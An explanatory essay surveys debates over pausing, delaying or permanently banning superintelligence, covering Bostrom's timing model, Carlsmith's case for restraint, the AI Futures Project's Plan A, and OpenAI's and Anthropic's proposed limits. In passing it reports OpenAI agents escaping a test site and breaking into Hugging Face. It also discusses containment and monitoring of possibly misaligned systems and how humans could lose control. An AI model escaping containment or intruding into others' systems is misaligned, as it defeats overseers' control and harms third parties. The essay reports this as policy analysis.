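The objection about self-government is stronger. Yampolskiy compares humanity under a benevolent superintelligence to a baby with good parents, far better off than it would be alone but not in charge. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes how people might lose control without any rebellion by machines. A chief executive whose rivals use AI advisers has to use one too. The advice is consistently good and comes faster than anyone can check it, until the executive's job is to click "yes, go ahead". The same could happen to a government, whose elections would continue but decide very little.

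Better engineering makes this problem worse, because people have less reason to overrule advice as it becomes more reliable. A law could reserve certain decisions for people, but a country that obeyed it might fall behind one that did not. One counterargument is that patients already follow their doctors without losing their freedom, because they can change doctors. Delegating decisions would likewise be a choice as long as people could take them back. Aguirre doubts that they could, and thinks such systems would become as hard to turn off as oil companies or the internet.

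Stop AI also says that human thought should always remain "at the forefront of intelligence", and that people who enjoy their work would lose their purpose along with their jobs. This objection can support a permanent ban on its own, because even a perfectly safe superintelligence would outthink everyone. Yampolskiy does not share it. He calls the loss of meaning "ikigai risk", after the Japanese word for a reason for living, but he told The Great Simplification, "I don't think we're going to be bored." He points out that retired people socialise and go fishing, and he expects virtual worlds to offer much more.

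H.F., the forum writer who briefly argued for a world without superintelligence, imagined humans remaining the dominant intelligence for more than 10,000 years. That world would also reject life extension beyond modest medical gains, so lives would last no more than about a century. Most of the effective altruists H.F. had spoken to found that future undesirable.

Campaigners for a pause can leave open whether superintelligence should ever be built. In *Pause World*, Elmore expects that once a treaty has stopped the race, people will ask how much AI they *should* build instead of how much they can. They could then decide against building superintelligence.

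### Is Aguirre one of them?

Finke describes Aguirre as someone who would rule out certain levels of AI for good, and much of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* fits that description. Aguirre wants to "close the gates" to superintelligence and to any AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He calls such AI a potential "replacement species" and compares a person trying to control a superintelligence to a fern trying to control General Motors. Even if its bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not keep up with what the company was doing. He cites Yampolskiy's book on the subject and writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact".

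He chose "approaches" deliberately. In a footnote he explains that the formal results are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics, and that he hopes some very different kind of general intelligence might have provable safety properties. Elsewhere he writes of not replacing humanity "at least for a while!" He says people may later choose to build "genuinely controllable AGI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds the best humans, if that proves possible. They may also decide to let machines run the world, provided they first gain a deep scientific understanding of them and hold a global discussion. Because he leaves these choices open, he is not opposed to superintelligence in principle.

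His detailed proposals are consistent with this. He would initially cap training at 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold in the Sanders-Casar pause, and let governments adjust the cap. Developers of the most capable systems would need a licence, which would require safety guarantees before development. He uses "guarantee" to mean a probability and a good reason to believe it. That standard is demanding, but a system could meet it without being a perpetual safety machine.

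By September 2026 Aguirre was beginning with the condition for ending a ban. The wording that Marcus recommended to Congress leaves the decision to an independent authority. In *Statement*, issued on 24 September, Aguirre (2026) asks every country for licensing rules under which companies guarantee that their systems are "controllable and safe", before development and again before release. He also wants a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement, and gives no condition for ending it. The statement omits the global discussion that the earlier terms included. If the omission is deliberate, the new terms would be easier to meet, but a statement of a few sentences may have had no room for it.

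Finke's description is wrong, or at best incomplete. Aguirre thinks that nobody should ever build a superintelligence that people cannot control, and he strongly doubts that a controllable one is possible. He asks for a conditional ban and expects it to last a very long time.

### How much influence they have

More people accept Yampolskiy's arguments than his conclusion that superintelligence should never be built. Aguirre accepts most of the reasoning but leaves open the possibility of building it later. MIRI's researchers are about as pessimistic as anyone in the field, yet the title of their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggests a delay rather than a permanent ban.

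The larger street protests ask for less than Stop AI does. Futurism reported on a 2026 march in San Francisco by Stop the AI Race, which was asking for a pause. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, called the march the biggest AI safety protest in US history. At its next march there, in July, the group demanded that every major laboratory's chief executive promise to pause frontier development if all the others credibly did the same (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, joined the earlier march. People who want superintelligence never to exist can march for a pause as a step towards that goal, so the crowd may have included more of them than the demand suggested.

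Stop AI plans to bring 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, or about 12 million people in the United States. Reichstadter had already left the group when he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025, and he sat there alone. The permanent ban has made more progress in Congress, where two legislators from outside AI safety wrote it into a bill.

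## Researchers who want development slowed, not stopped

Yampolskiy would rule out superintelligence permanently because he thinks no amount of research could make it safe. Other researchers also expect it to be dangerous, but think that building it more slowly would reduce the danger. How long to wait depends on how much safer the delay would make it and what people would lose by waiting.

### When another year of waiting pays

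Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that research cuts this risk by a quarter each year. Suppose also that each year of waiting does as much harm as one extra percentage point of risk, because people die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured, or in a war or pandemic it could have prevented.

| Years waited | Risk of catastrophe | Points that another year would cut |
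|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 15.0% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 11.3% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8.4% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.7% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 3.6% | 0.9 |

The first year of waiting cuts the risk from AI by five percentage points and adds one point of risk from other dangers, so it is worthwhile. Waiting remains worthwhile until year six, when the risk from AI is about 3.6% and another year would cut it by less than a point. Someone who reasoned this way would want a six-year delay and would then take a risk that sounds reckless, building a superintelligence with about a 1 in 28 chance of causing a catastrophe. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) also weighed the danger of AI against the other dangers of waiting, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity".

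If research never lowers the risk, each year of waiting loses a point and gains nothing, so the only choice is between building now and never building. That choice depends on whether giving up the benefits for good would be worse than a one in five chance of catastrophe. The choice is the same if research lowers the risk very slowly, because with these numbers waiting is worthwhile only if research would remove more than a twentieth of the risk in the first year.

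Yampolskiy thinks the risk of catastrophe is close to 100% and will stay there, so he favors a permanent ban. Yudkowsky and Soares expect most of the progress on safety to come several decades from now, so they would wait that long. Someone who expects steady progress would wait a few years. These people could agree on how good a safe superintelligence would be and how bad a catastrophe would be, and still disagree about whether to delay superintelligence or ban it permanently.

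### Bostrom's count of the lives lost by waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book introduced many people to the dangers of superintelligence, published a much more detailed version of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play is safe. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within several decades unless medicine improves enormously.

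In his simplest model, the only options are to build superintelligence immediately or never. He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the chance that it kills everyone is *x*, building it gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average. That is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, *x* would have to be below 33%.

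Bostrom then lets people wait while research makes the system safer. The wait that gives people alive today the longest lives on average is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of building superintelligence today and *r* is the rate at which research lowers it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before superintelligence (2.5%, or one in 40) and *m*₁ afterwards (about 0.07%, or one in 1,400). If the logarithm is negative, people should not wait. For the risk in the illustration, which starts at 20% and falls by a quarter each year, the formula gives a wait of 3.3 years. This is shorter than six years because, at Bostrom's death rate, more people die during each year of waiting.

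The results for very high risks are stranger. If the risk is 98% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about sixteen years. If it stays at 98%, people should never build superintelligence, which Bostrom mentions as a corner case. But if it stays at 95%, below the threshold of 97%, they should build it at once. Few people would accept that last answer, even for themselves, so Bostrom also tries versions in which people value the next ten years of life more than ten years in the distant future, or in which extra years matter less to someone who already expects a very long life. Both changes usually lengthen the wait, though seldom by much. He finds that long waits make sense only when the risk starts very high and falls at a moderate speed. If it falls very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls, people gain little by waiting.

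The best date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose and less time to wait than someone who is young and comfortable, so a government that gave priority to the worst off would build superintelligence sooner. If doctors learned to slow ageing without it, everyone could wait longer.

### A pause after building and before deployment

Bostrom thinks waiting is most useful just after an advanced system has been built, because researchers can then probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. He expects this research to progress very fast for some weeks or months, fast for perhaps another year, at an ordinary pace for several years, and very little after that.

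In this version of the model, the best plan is usually to pause for between a few months and a few years when the system is ready but not yet in full use. Speeding up development to reach that stage sooner can even be worthwhile. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also adds safety tests to the model, which a dangerous system is more likely to fail. For people who can run such tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance.

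This is control before deployment, and it conflicts directly with the 2025 statement's ban on development. It also puts a rough number on Ball's objection, because such a ban would eliminate the months in which researchers learn fastest.

But the model leaves out the main danger of that stage, which is that the system could escape while people are studying it. In the model, a catastrophe can happen only when people launch the system. Bostrom does consider a version in which the yearly death rate doubles once such systems exist, for example because AI helps to spread biological weapons, and this change shortens the pause. He does not include a system that breaks out of its test site, as OpenAI's agents did in July. If that risk were large, researchers might do better to pause before building the system, even if they learned more slowly.

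### Replies to Bostrom

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summed up the paper in a headline ending "so we should go for it", though he mentioned underneath that a pause might make sense at the very end (Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*). Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, read the paper similarly. In *Full speed ahead*, he treats it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

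Bostrom's claim is narrower than either reading suggests. He counts only people who are already alive, and he says the models do not imply any particular policy. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". In his preface to the forum version, he says he had planned to repeat the analysis for future generations too, but set that aside and may never do it.

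Counting future generations could completely change the answer, because extinction would prevent them from ever existing, while a delay would only postpone their lives. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. Defenders of the 2026 paper can fairly reply that most governments give little thought to people who will live thousands of years from now. But even without a theory about future generations, many parents would refuse a gamble that lengthened their own lives on average and had a large chance of killing their children.

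The death rate in the model is also too high for short delays. The model uses 2.5% a year, which would mean 200 million deaths among eight billion people. About 60 million people actually die each year, or 0.75%, which agrees with Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. He gets 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today will die much later than next year. With 0.75% in his formula, the best wait in the illustration rises from 3.3 years to about 7.5 years.

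This last objection comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He discussed Bostrom's paper in March 2026, in the tenth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He calls it "a morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when the whole human future is at risk. For humanity as a whole, he thinks the main danger of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. He puts that chance at roughly 0.1% a year. If waiting added only that much danger each year, the delay in the illustration would last fourteen years instead of six, and the risk from AI would by then be below 0.4%.

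### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith argues that making AI safe takes time, and that everyone may die if developers don't have enough of it before each new step. Some opponents of restraint admit that this could happen and still reject any slowdown. He sums up their position for cases where there isn't enough time as "our plan is to die". He thinks a wiser civilisation would delay superintelligence by at least several years. Short of that, he wants people to be able to slow down if the evidence gets worse, which he calls "building the brakes". In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked for a similar US government effort to build the tools for a slowdown in case one is needed (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

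He also thinks people are too quick to assume that rival countries must race. Suppose a government believes there is a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and only a 10% chance if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the government has reason to race too. But if the rival is going slowly, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and hardly any victory would be worth that. Each country would then want to go slowly as long as it trusted the other to do the same. This reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger or can't check what the other is doing.

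Compliance is difficult to check. Training methods improve so fast that, by Carlsmith's estimate, if a leading developer stopped, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years. A large group of countries that controlled chips could probably prevent this for a few years, but he doubts they could do so for decades without frightening levels of surveillance.

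Restarting may be even harder. Within one country, a company can show its plans to a neutral regulator, as aircraft makers do, and the regulator can approve the next step without passing the company's secrets to competitors. Between the United States and China, no regulator would be neutral enough. To judge whether an American system was safe, an international body would need to know how it worked, and Washington would assume that the body's Chinese staff would send the details home, where a secret project could use them. The two governments might therefore agree to stop and then find no acceptable way to approve a restart, even if both wanted one.

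Carlsmith suggests that AI tools might help check a system without revealing its secrets, or that the two countries could share those secrets. Sharing them would require the leading country to give up its lead.

### When the balance could tip

Like Ball, Carlsmith worries most that a halt would concentrate power, either in a single AI project or in one country so strong that nobody could defy it. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian states. A badly designed halt could provoke a backlash, and a long one would leave people exposed to other disasters.

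Carlsmith therefore thinks restraint could eventually do more harm than good, even while AI is still dangerous. For example, if research had cut the risk of losing control to 3% by 2032, and the only halt available would give one government command of every large data centre on Earth, he could consistently reject that halt and still support a better one. He criticises advocates who would keep restrictions in place over a risk of 1% or less, and those who would wait for formal proof or an extremely thorough consensus. His objection applies to PauseAI's demand for provably safe AI, and probably to the consensus that the 2025 statement requires.

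Carlsmith gives no figure at which the balance tips. That is reasonable, since any figure would depend on which halt is available, but it makes his position hard to turn into law. A company that wanted to go ahead could always claim that the balance had already tipped. An independent judge would have to decide, which raises the problem of secrets again.

Carlsmith disagrees most firmly with people who would give up technical safety work and campaign only for a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this, since they would rather wait for biologically enhanced researchers. He expects that to take well over a decade, because scientists would have to develop the enhancements, and the enhanced people would have to grow up and then do the research. A halt of only a few years does little good unless alignment research continues throughout. He wants AI systems to do much of that research, so any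 rules would have to leave enough computing power and access to fairly capable models for it.

For the same reason he, like Karnofsky, would have developers stop and restart repeatedly, meeting a safety standard before each new level of ability, rather than pause once until somebody solves the problem.

### A plan to reach superintelligence in 2040

In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed plan for a slowdown of this kind. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it by ten years. The text quoted by Axios calls for several companies in several countries to be "scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence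 instead of racing each other in secrecy".

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments would first control the sale of new AI chips and track down existing ones. The team thinks the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. They would move the chips to registered data centres, and each government could inspect the centres in the other's territory. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

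The governments would then forbid the sudden leaps in ability that might follow if AI took over AI research. Companies would keep training better models, but only up to a ceiling that both countries raised at the same time and by the same amount. The companies would also have to publish their research, which Kokotajlo told Axios means "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a finished model. Outsiders could then look for unsafe methods and hidden biases, and other companies and countries could catch up, so that no single company or country held all the power.

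In the mid-2030s, everyone would pause AI development at systems about as capable as the best human experts. These systems might not be fully aligned, so the plan relies on keeping them under control in sealed data centres, where other companies' AI systems would monitor them and people would investigate anything suspicious. Vast numbers of the contained systems would work on alignment, and researchers would first try to make them honest enough for people to trust the results. If this succeeded, people would let development resume around 2040 and continue to superintelligence.

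In a longer account, given in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved alignment by 2040. He therefore hopes the pause will end by 2040, but its end depends on solving alignment, as in a conditional ban. It would begin much closer to superintelligence than MIRI's ban would.

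Even with development slowed, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Kokotajlo told Semafor, which described the plan as a "temporary pause", that "we're not exactly de-growthers". Mowshowitz complained in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Axios's summary, "slow everything down", invited an obvious misunderstanding, though he admitted it was technically right.

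### Why not stop completely?

Alexander gives several reasons for moving as fast as safety allows. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse, and he notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips that inspectors missed could be used to build a dangerous AI in somewhat over a decade. He also shares MIRI's worry that training will keep getting cheaper and Carlsmith's worry about other disasters. He concludes that the delay should last decades at most.

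One of the plan's co-authors, comparing it with a complete halt, puts the chance that the agreement would dissolve or be badly weakened within five years at roughly 35 to 40%, with wide uncertainty. If it collapsed after three years of slow progress, people would have had three years of help from better AI, whereas a halt would have gained them little besides time. He would be more willing to halt if he expected the agreement to last, but even then he would want superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years.

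Critics on the same forum preferred the halt because it is simpler. "Don't train anything new" is a rule that inspectors can apply, while the plan requires officials to make fine judgements about safety year after year, at dozens of companies, with systems close to the most dangerous level. They doubted governments would do this well.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a different objection, that the plan might make the danger worse. Companies would go on building data centres during the slowdown, and the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement then failed, the race would restart with about 10,000 times as much computing power, and AI could improve far more suddenly than it would have without the plan.

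To address this danger, the proposal would put new American data centres in places like Mongolia and new Chinese ones in places like Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland, or would fit them with switches that let the rival disable them. This would work only if governments actually destroyed the world's most valuable property during a crisis. MIRI's draft treaty mostly avoids the problem because it would stop frontier training.

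Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that anything like the plan will happen at between 5 and 20%. Even if it did, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and he calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### How a delay could become permanent

None of these researchers wants to rule out superintelligence forever. Carlsmith thinks deciding never to build it would be "a serious mistake". Bostrom lists a permanent ban among the ways a pause could go wrong. He fears a short moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban", either because somebody makes it permanent or because governments keep extending it.

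He describes how a delay could become permanent without anyone wanting it to. Leaders could always prefer to launch superintelligence a little later, like a swimmer at the edge of a cold lake who intends to get in, but not this minute, and feels the same a minute later. Or the leaders might be healthy and middle-aged, with good reason to wait another twenty years. After that, a new set of healthy, middle-aged leaders would have the same reason.

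Bostrom thinks competition would normally keep a delay from becoming permanent, because somebody would lose patience and go ahead. A company that used its lead to do more safety work could wait only until its rivals caught up. A national moratorium could last much longer, especially if it came from a popular movement that made the idea of superintelligence shameful. He considers a strictly enforced worldwide ban the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

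The 2040 plan would create some of the conditions he fears. Two governments would decide together when to raise the ceiling, and either could refuse. Their citizens would also be in less of a hurry. In Alexander's account, a yearly payment to every American reaches the equivalent of $1.6 million in 2035, and AI has probably cured ageing by the time the superintelligence is due. He would be content for the AI systems to take until 2100 if they needed it.

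But if AI below superintelligence had already cured most diseases, waiting would do much less harm. A longer wait would then be optimal under Bostrom's own model, and not the kind of mistake he has in mind. He thinks people should still launch superintelligence eventually, as long as it would make their lives much better and research was still making it safer.

Carlsmith, like Yudkowsky and Soares, doubts that a permanent ban could last. If he is right, governments that kept postponing the decision would leave superintelligence to be built by whoever broke the rules first. That developer would probably be in a hurry and might have done very little safety research.

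## OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for limits on development

The companies that would be subject to a halt have at times promised to pause or stop development themselves. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, put off deploying new ones, or both, if the models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI said it would "halt further development", and Meta said it would "stop development", if they could no longer operate their systems safely. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders collected these promises for the launch of his bill and complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep them.

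All three promises were conditional pauses, which begin when a model becomes too dangerous and end when the safeguards catch up. Their weakness is that each company sets its own test, grades the result and can change the test. OpenAI came close to having to apply its own promise in August 2026, when it announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework, in one of its models. According to ControlAI's Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, the Financial Times reported days later that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed such ratings. OpenAI did pause parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported, but it released Astra early in September. Only OpenAI could decide whether failing to rule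 out a danger should be treated the same as finding one.

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. It argues that a company that stops alone lets less careful developers take the lead. It has long defended its own existence in similar terms, describing a "calculated bet", in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that if powerful AI is coming anyway, companies focused on safety should be at the frontier. But Anthropic was already making that bet when it promised to pause in 2023. The argument for abandoning such a promise is strongest when rivals are close behind and stopping is expensive, which is also when the promise matters most.

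### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

By autumn 2026, some people in the industry wanted limits on how intelligent a model may be. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* hearing the idea discussed at an AI conference in Berkeley in early October. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted a version of it in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

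They proposed two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in full in a comment on *People must remain in control of the future*. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their statement that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They think every frontier laboratory should be willing to make this commitment.

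Altman and Brockman would apply the limits even to a perfectly aligned AI, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Aguirre made much the same point when he compared a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors, but he concluded that companies should not build one. Altman and Brockman think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they would let it get further ahead of people only as people become better able to understand it.

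Downes, who writes mostly about online learning, called the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes what the post requires today, because its principle doesn't restrict anything without a number. If companies agreed on a strict number, the same principle could stop them immediately.

### Perplexity, with four words

OpenAI would use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a shared standard and published the company's own scores, although they show competitors where OpenAI stands.

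Suppose a model reads a four-word test passage from left to right and, before seeing each word, gives the correct one a probability of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 in turn. Their product is 1/256. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/4 would get the same product, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model might give the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The product is then 1/64, and the perplexity falls to about 2.8. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here falls from 2 bits per word to 1.5.

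Under a limit of 3, a company could build the first model but not the second. Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Pachocki wants each company to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its AI had reached a set milestone.

A perplexity limit would avoid one weakness of the compute limits in MIRI's draft treaty, which allow more capable models as training methods improve. If a new algorithm let a company reach a perplexity of 3 with a tenth of the computing power, the company would still have to stop at 3. A METR employee, speaking personally, preferred perplexity to compute for this reason, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of reactions to the idea, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

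It would be hard to know where to set the limit. Altman and Brockman want to restrict how far AI exceeds people, but a perplexity of 3 can't be compared with human ability until somebody works out what a model with that score can do. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Companies could therefore agree on a limit and discover, on reaching it, that it allowed more capable AI than they intended.

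### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code, and trainers reward good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss, so a limit on loss would have treated them equally. But GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

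Kaplan also expects that if the limit kept companies from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also spend the wait finding better training methods to use once the limit rose.

Mowshowitz also objects that different companies' scores are hard to compare. Models read text in pieces called tokens, which may be words or parts of words, and each company chooses how to divide the text. If a company divided the four-word passage into two long tokens and its model still gave the whole passage a probability of 1/256, the model's perplexity would rise from 4 to 16, making it look much weaker even though it hadn't changed. Inspectors could correct for this by measuring loss per letter. But scores also vary with the training data and other differences between families of models, which would be harder to correct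 for.

OpenAI's figures show how much a limit on loss could miss. By Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-5.2 was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4, although almost three years separated them. If companies had agreed in 2023 to go no further than GPT-4's perplexity, they could have built something very like GPT-5.2 anyway, and the agreement would have missed nearly all the progress in reasoning. It would have more effect now, because pretraining has improved rapidly since GPT-5.3 and OpenAI has a still stronger model in-house. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.)

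Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the frontier of open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a limit left unchanged for two years would still allow about one year's worth of progress. Ivanov considers halving the rate of progress the most that a limit could achieve, and isn't sure the estimate would apply under one. It comes from a period when no developer had a special reason to neglect pretraining, whereas under a limit every developer would have one.

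A limit on perplexity alone would therefore slow development rather than stop it, even while the limit stayed fixed. Perplexity could still be useful in combination with other measurements, which is how Pachocki wants to use it.

### What Amodei would write into law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published a proposal on 30 November, outlining a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In September, the first part, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), had urged companies to improve their models more slowly, while assuring readers that progress "will still seem fast". Part 2 appeared five weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected the White House to be unreceptive to any such law.

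Amodei rejects "stopping or pausing AI development" as "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It would cover a model from the start of its training, which avoids the gap left by rules that cover only public release. The company would have to assess the risks before training the model and again before using it internally. Government agencies, or private testers they licensed, would test the model, and outside evaluators would work in the company with roughly the same access as employees. If the government found an unacceptable risk to the public, it could block the training, internal use or public release of the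 model, but only through a defined procedure.

He treats recursive self-improvement separately, describing it as a spectrum in a passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. At one end, AI helps with routine programming, as it has for years. At the other, each model builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. To keep companies away from that end, he proposes that a company that trains a significantly more capable model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could make the wait much longer. Meanwhile, the company could still use the model for other things, including safety research.

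The last part of the law would set capability thresholds. A company whose model reached one could not train or deploy it without matching improvements in safety and security. Of Amodei's proposals, this is the most similar to OpenAI's and the closest to a ban.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these rules voluntarily. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve later ones, a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model, and a pause in general releases of frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

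### How much delay it would buy

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought Amodei's plan would still allow dangerous progress. Representative Greg Casar, whose bill with Sanders is the main rival proposal, responded, "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published the plan to reach superintelligence in 2040, estimated the delay. His team's model predicts that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI able to take over AI research completely by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Those are median estimates with a wide spread, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued throughout,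 would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay in pretraining would set them back only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue, although Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

Lifland supports the wait and most of the rest of the law, but he thinks that making the risk "very small", as Amodei hopes to, would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a national law cannot be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would let development resume only if China was determined to race regardless, and then only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

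A defender of Amodei could reply that these estimates cover only the waiting period. The agency could extend it, and under the capability thresholds a company might have to stop for years if its safety research made no progress. Lifland's team doubts that thresholds would work well at present, because nobody can assess the risks reliably enough to avoid disputes over which model is safe. It would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, because inspectors can measure it. The two sides disagree about what officials can judge, and the failures of company tests so far support Lifland's view.

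### A moving limit and a conditional ban

OpenAI's proposal and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence both amount to "not until it is safe", but OpenAI's moving limit, if strict, could stop more development than the statement's ban. If safety research achieved nothing for the next ten years, the statement would bar everyone from building a superintelligence but let companies build anything short of one. OpenAI's principles would require companies to stop at the first limit they could not justify passing, which could be well below superintelligence.

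If the research instead goes fairly well, satisfying the companies' own experts but only half of outside scientists, the statement's prohibition would stay in place, because lifting it requires broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. Under OpenAI's principles the safeguards need only be "sufficient", and in Pachocki's version each company makes its own commitment. Companies would probably go ahead, and by their own interpretation they would have kept their commitments.

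Where the limit is set matters as much as the standard for crossing it. The statement sets it at superintelligence, which nobody has built. A moving limit could start anywhere. If companies set the first one below the level of their best models, they would have to pause immediately, but if they set it at a level that would take three years to reach, they could carry on as before until 2029. In a separate post on AI policy, OpenAI has asked for shared standards on when development should "slow or stop", but those standards do not exist yet, so its competitors are free to continue for now.

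The burden of proof in these proposals differs less from that in a conditional ban than critics suggest. Altman and Brockman would require the developer to demonstrate safeguards before passing a limit. Amodei would require a company to have improved its safety measures by the time it reaches a capability threshold, but elsewhere the government would have to find an unacceptable risk before it could block a model. An agency that was short of staff, or whose head owed his job to a president who disliked regulation, might never make that finding. Development would then continue by default, whereas a conditional ban would stay in force if the agency did nothing.

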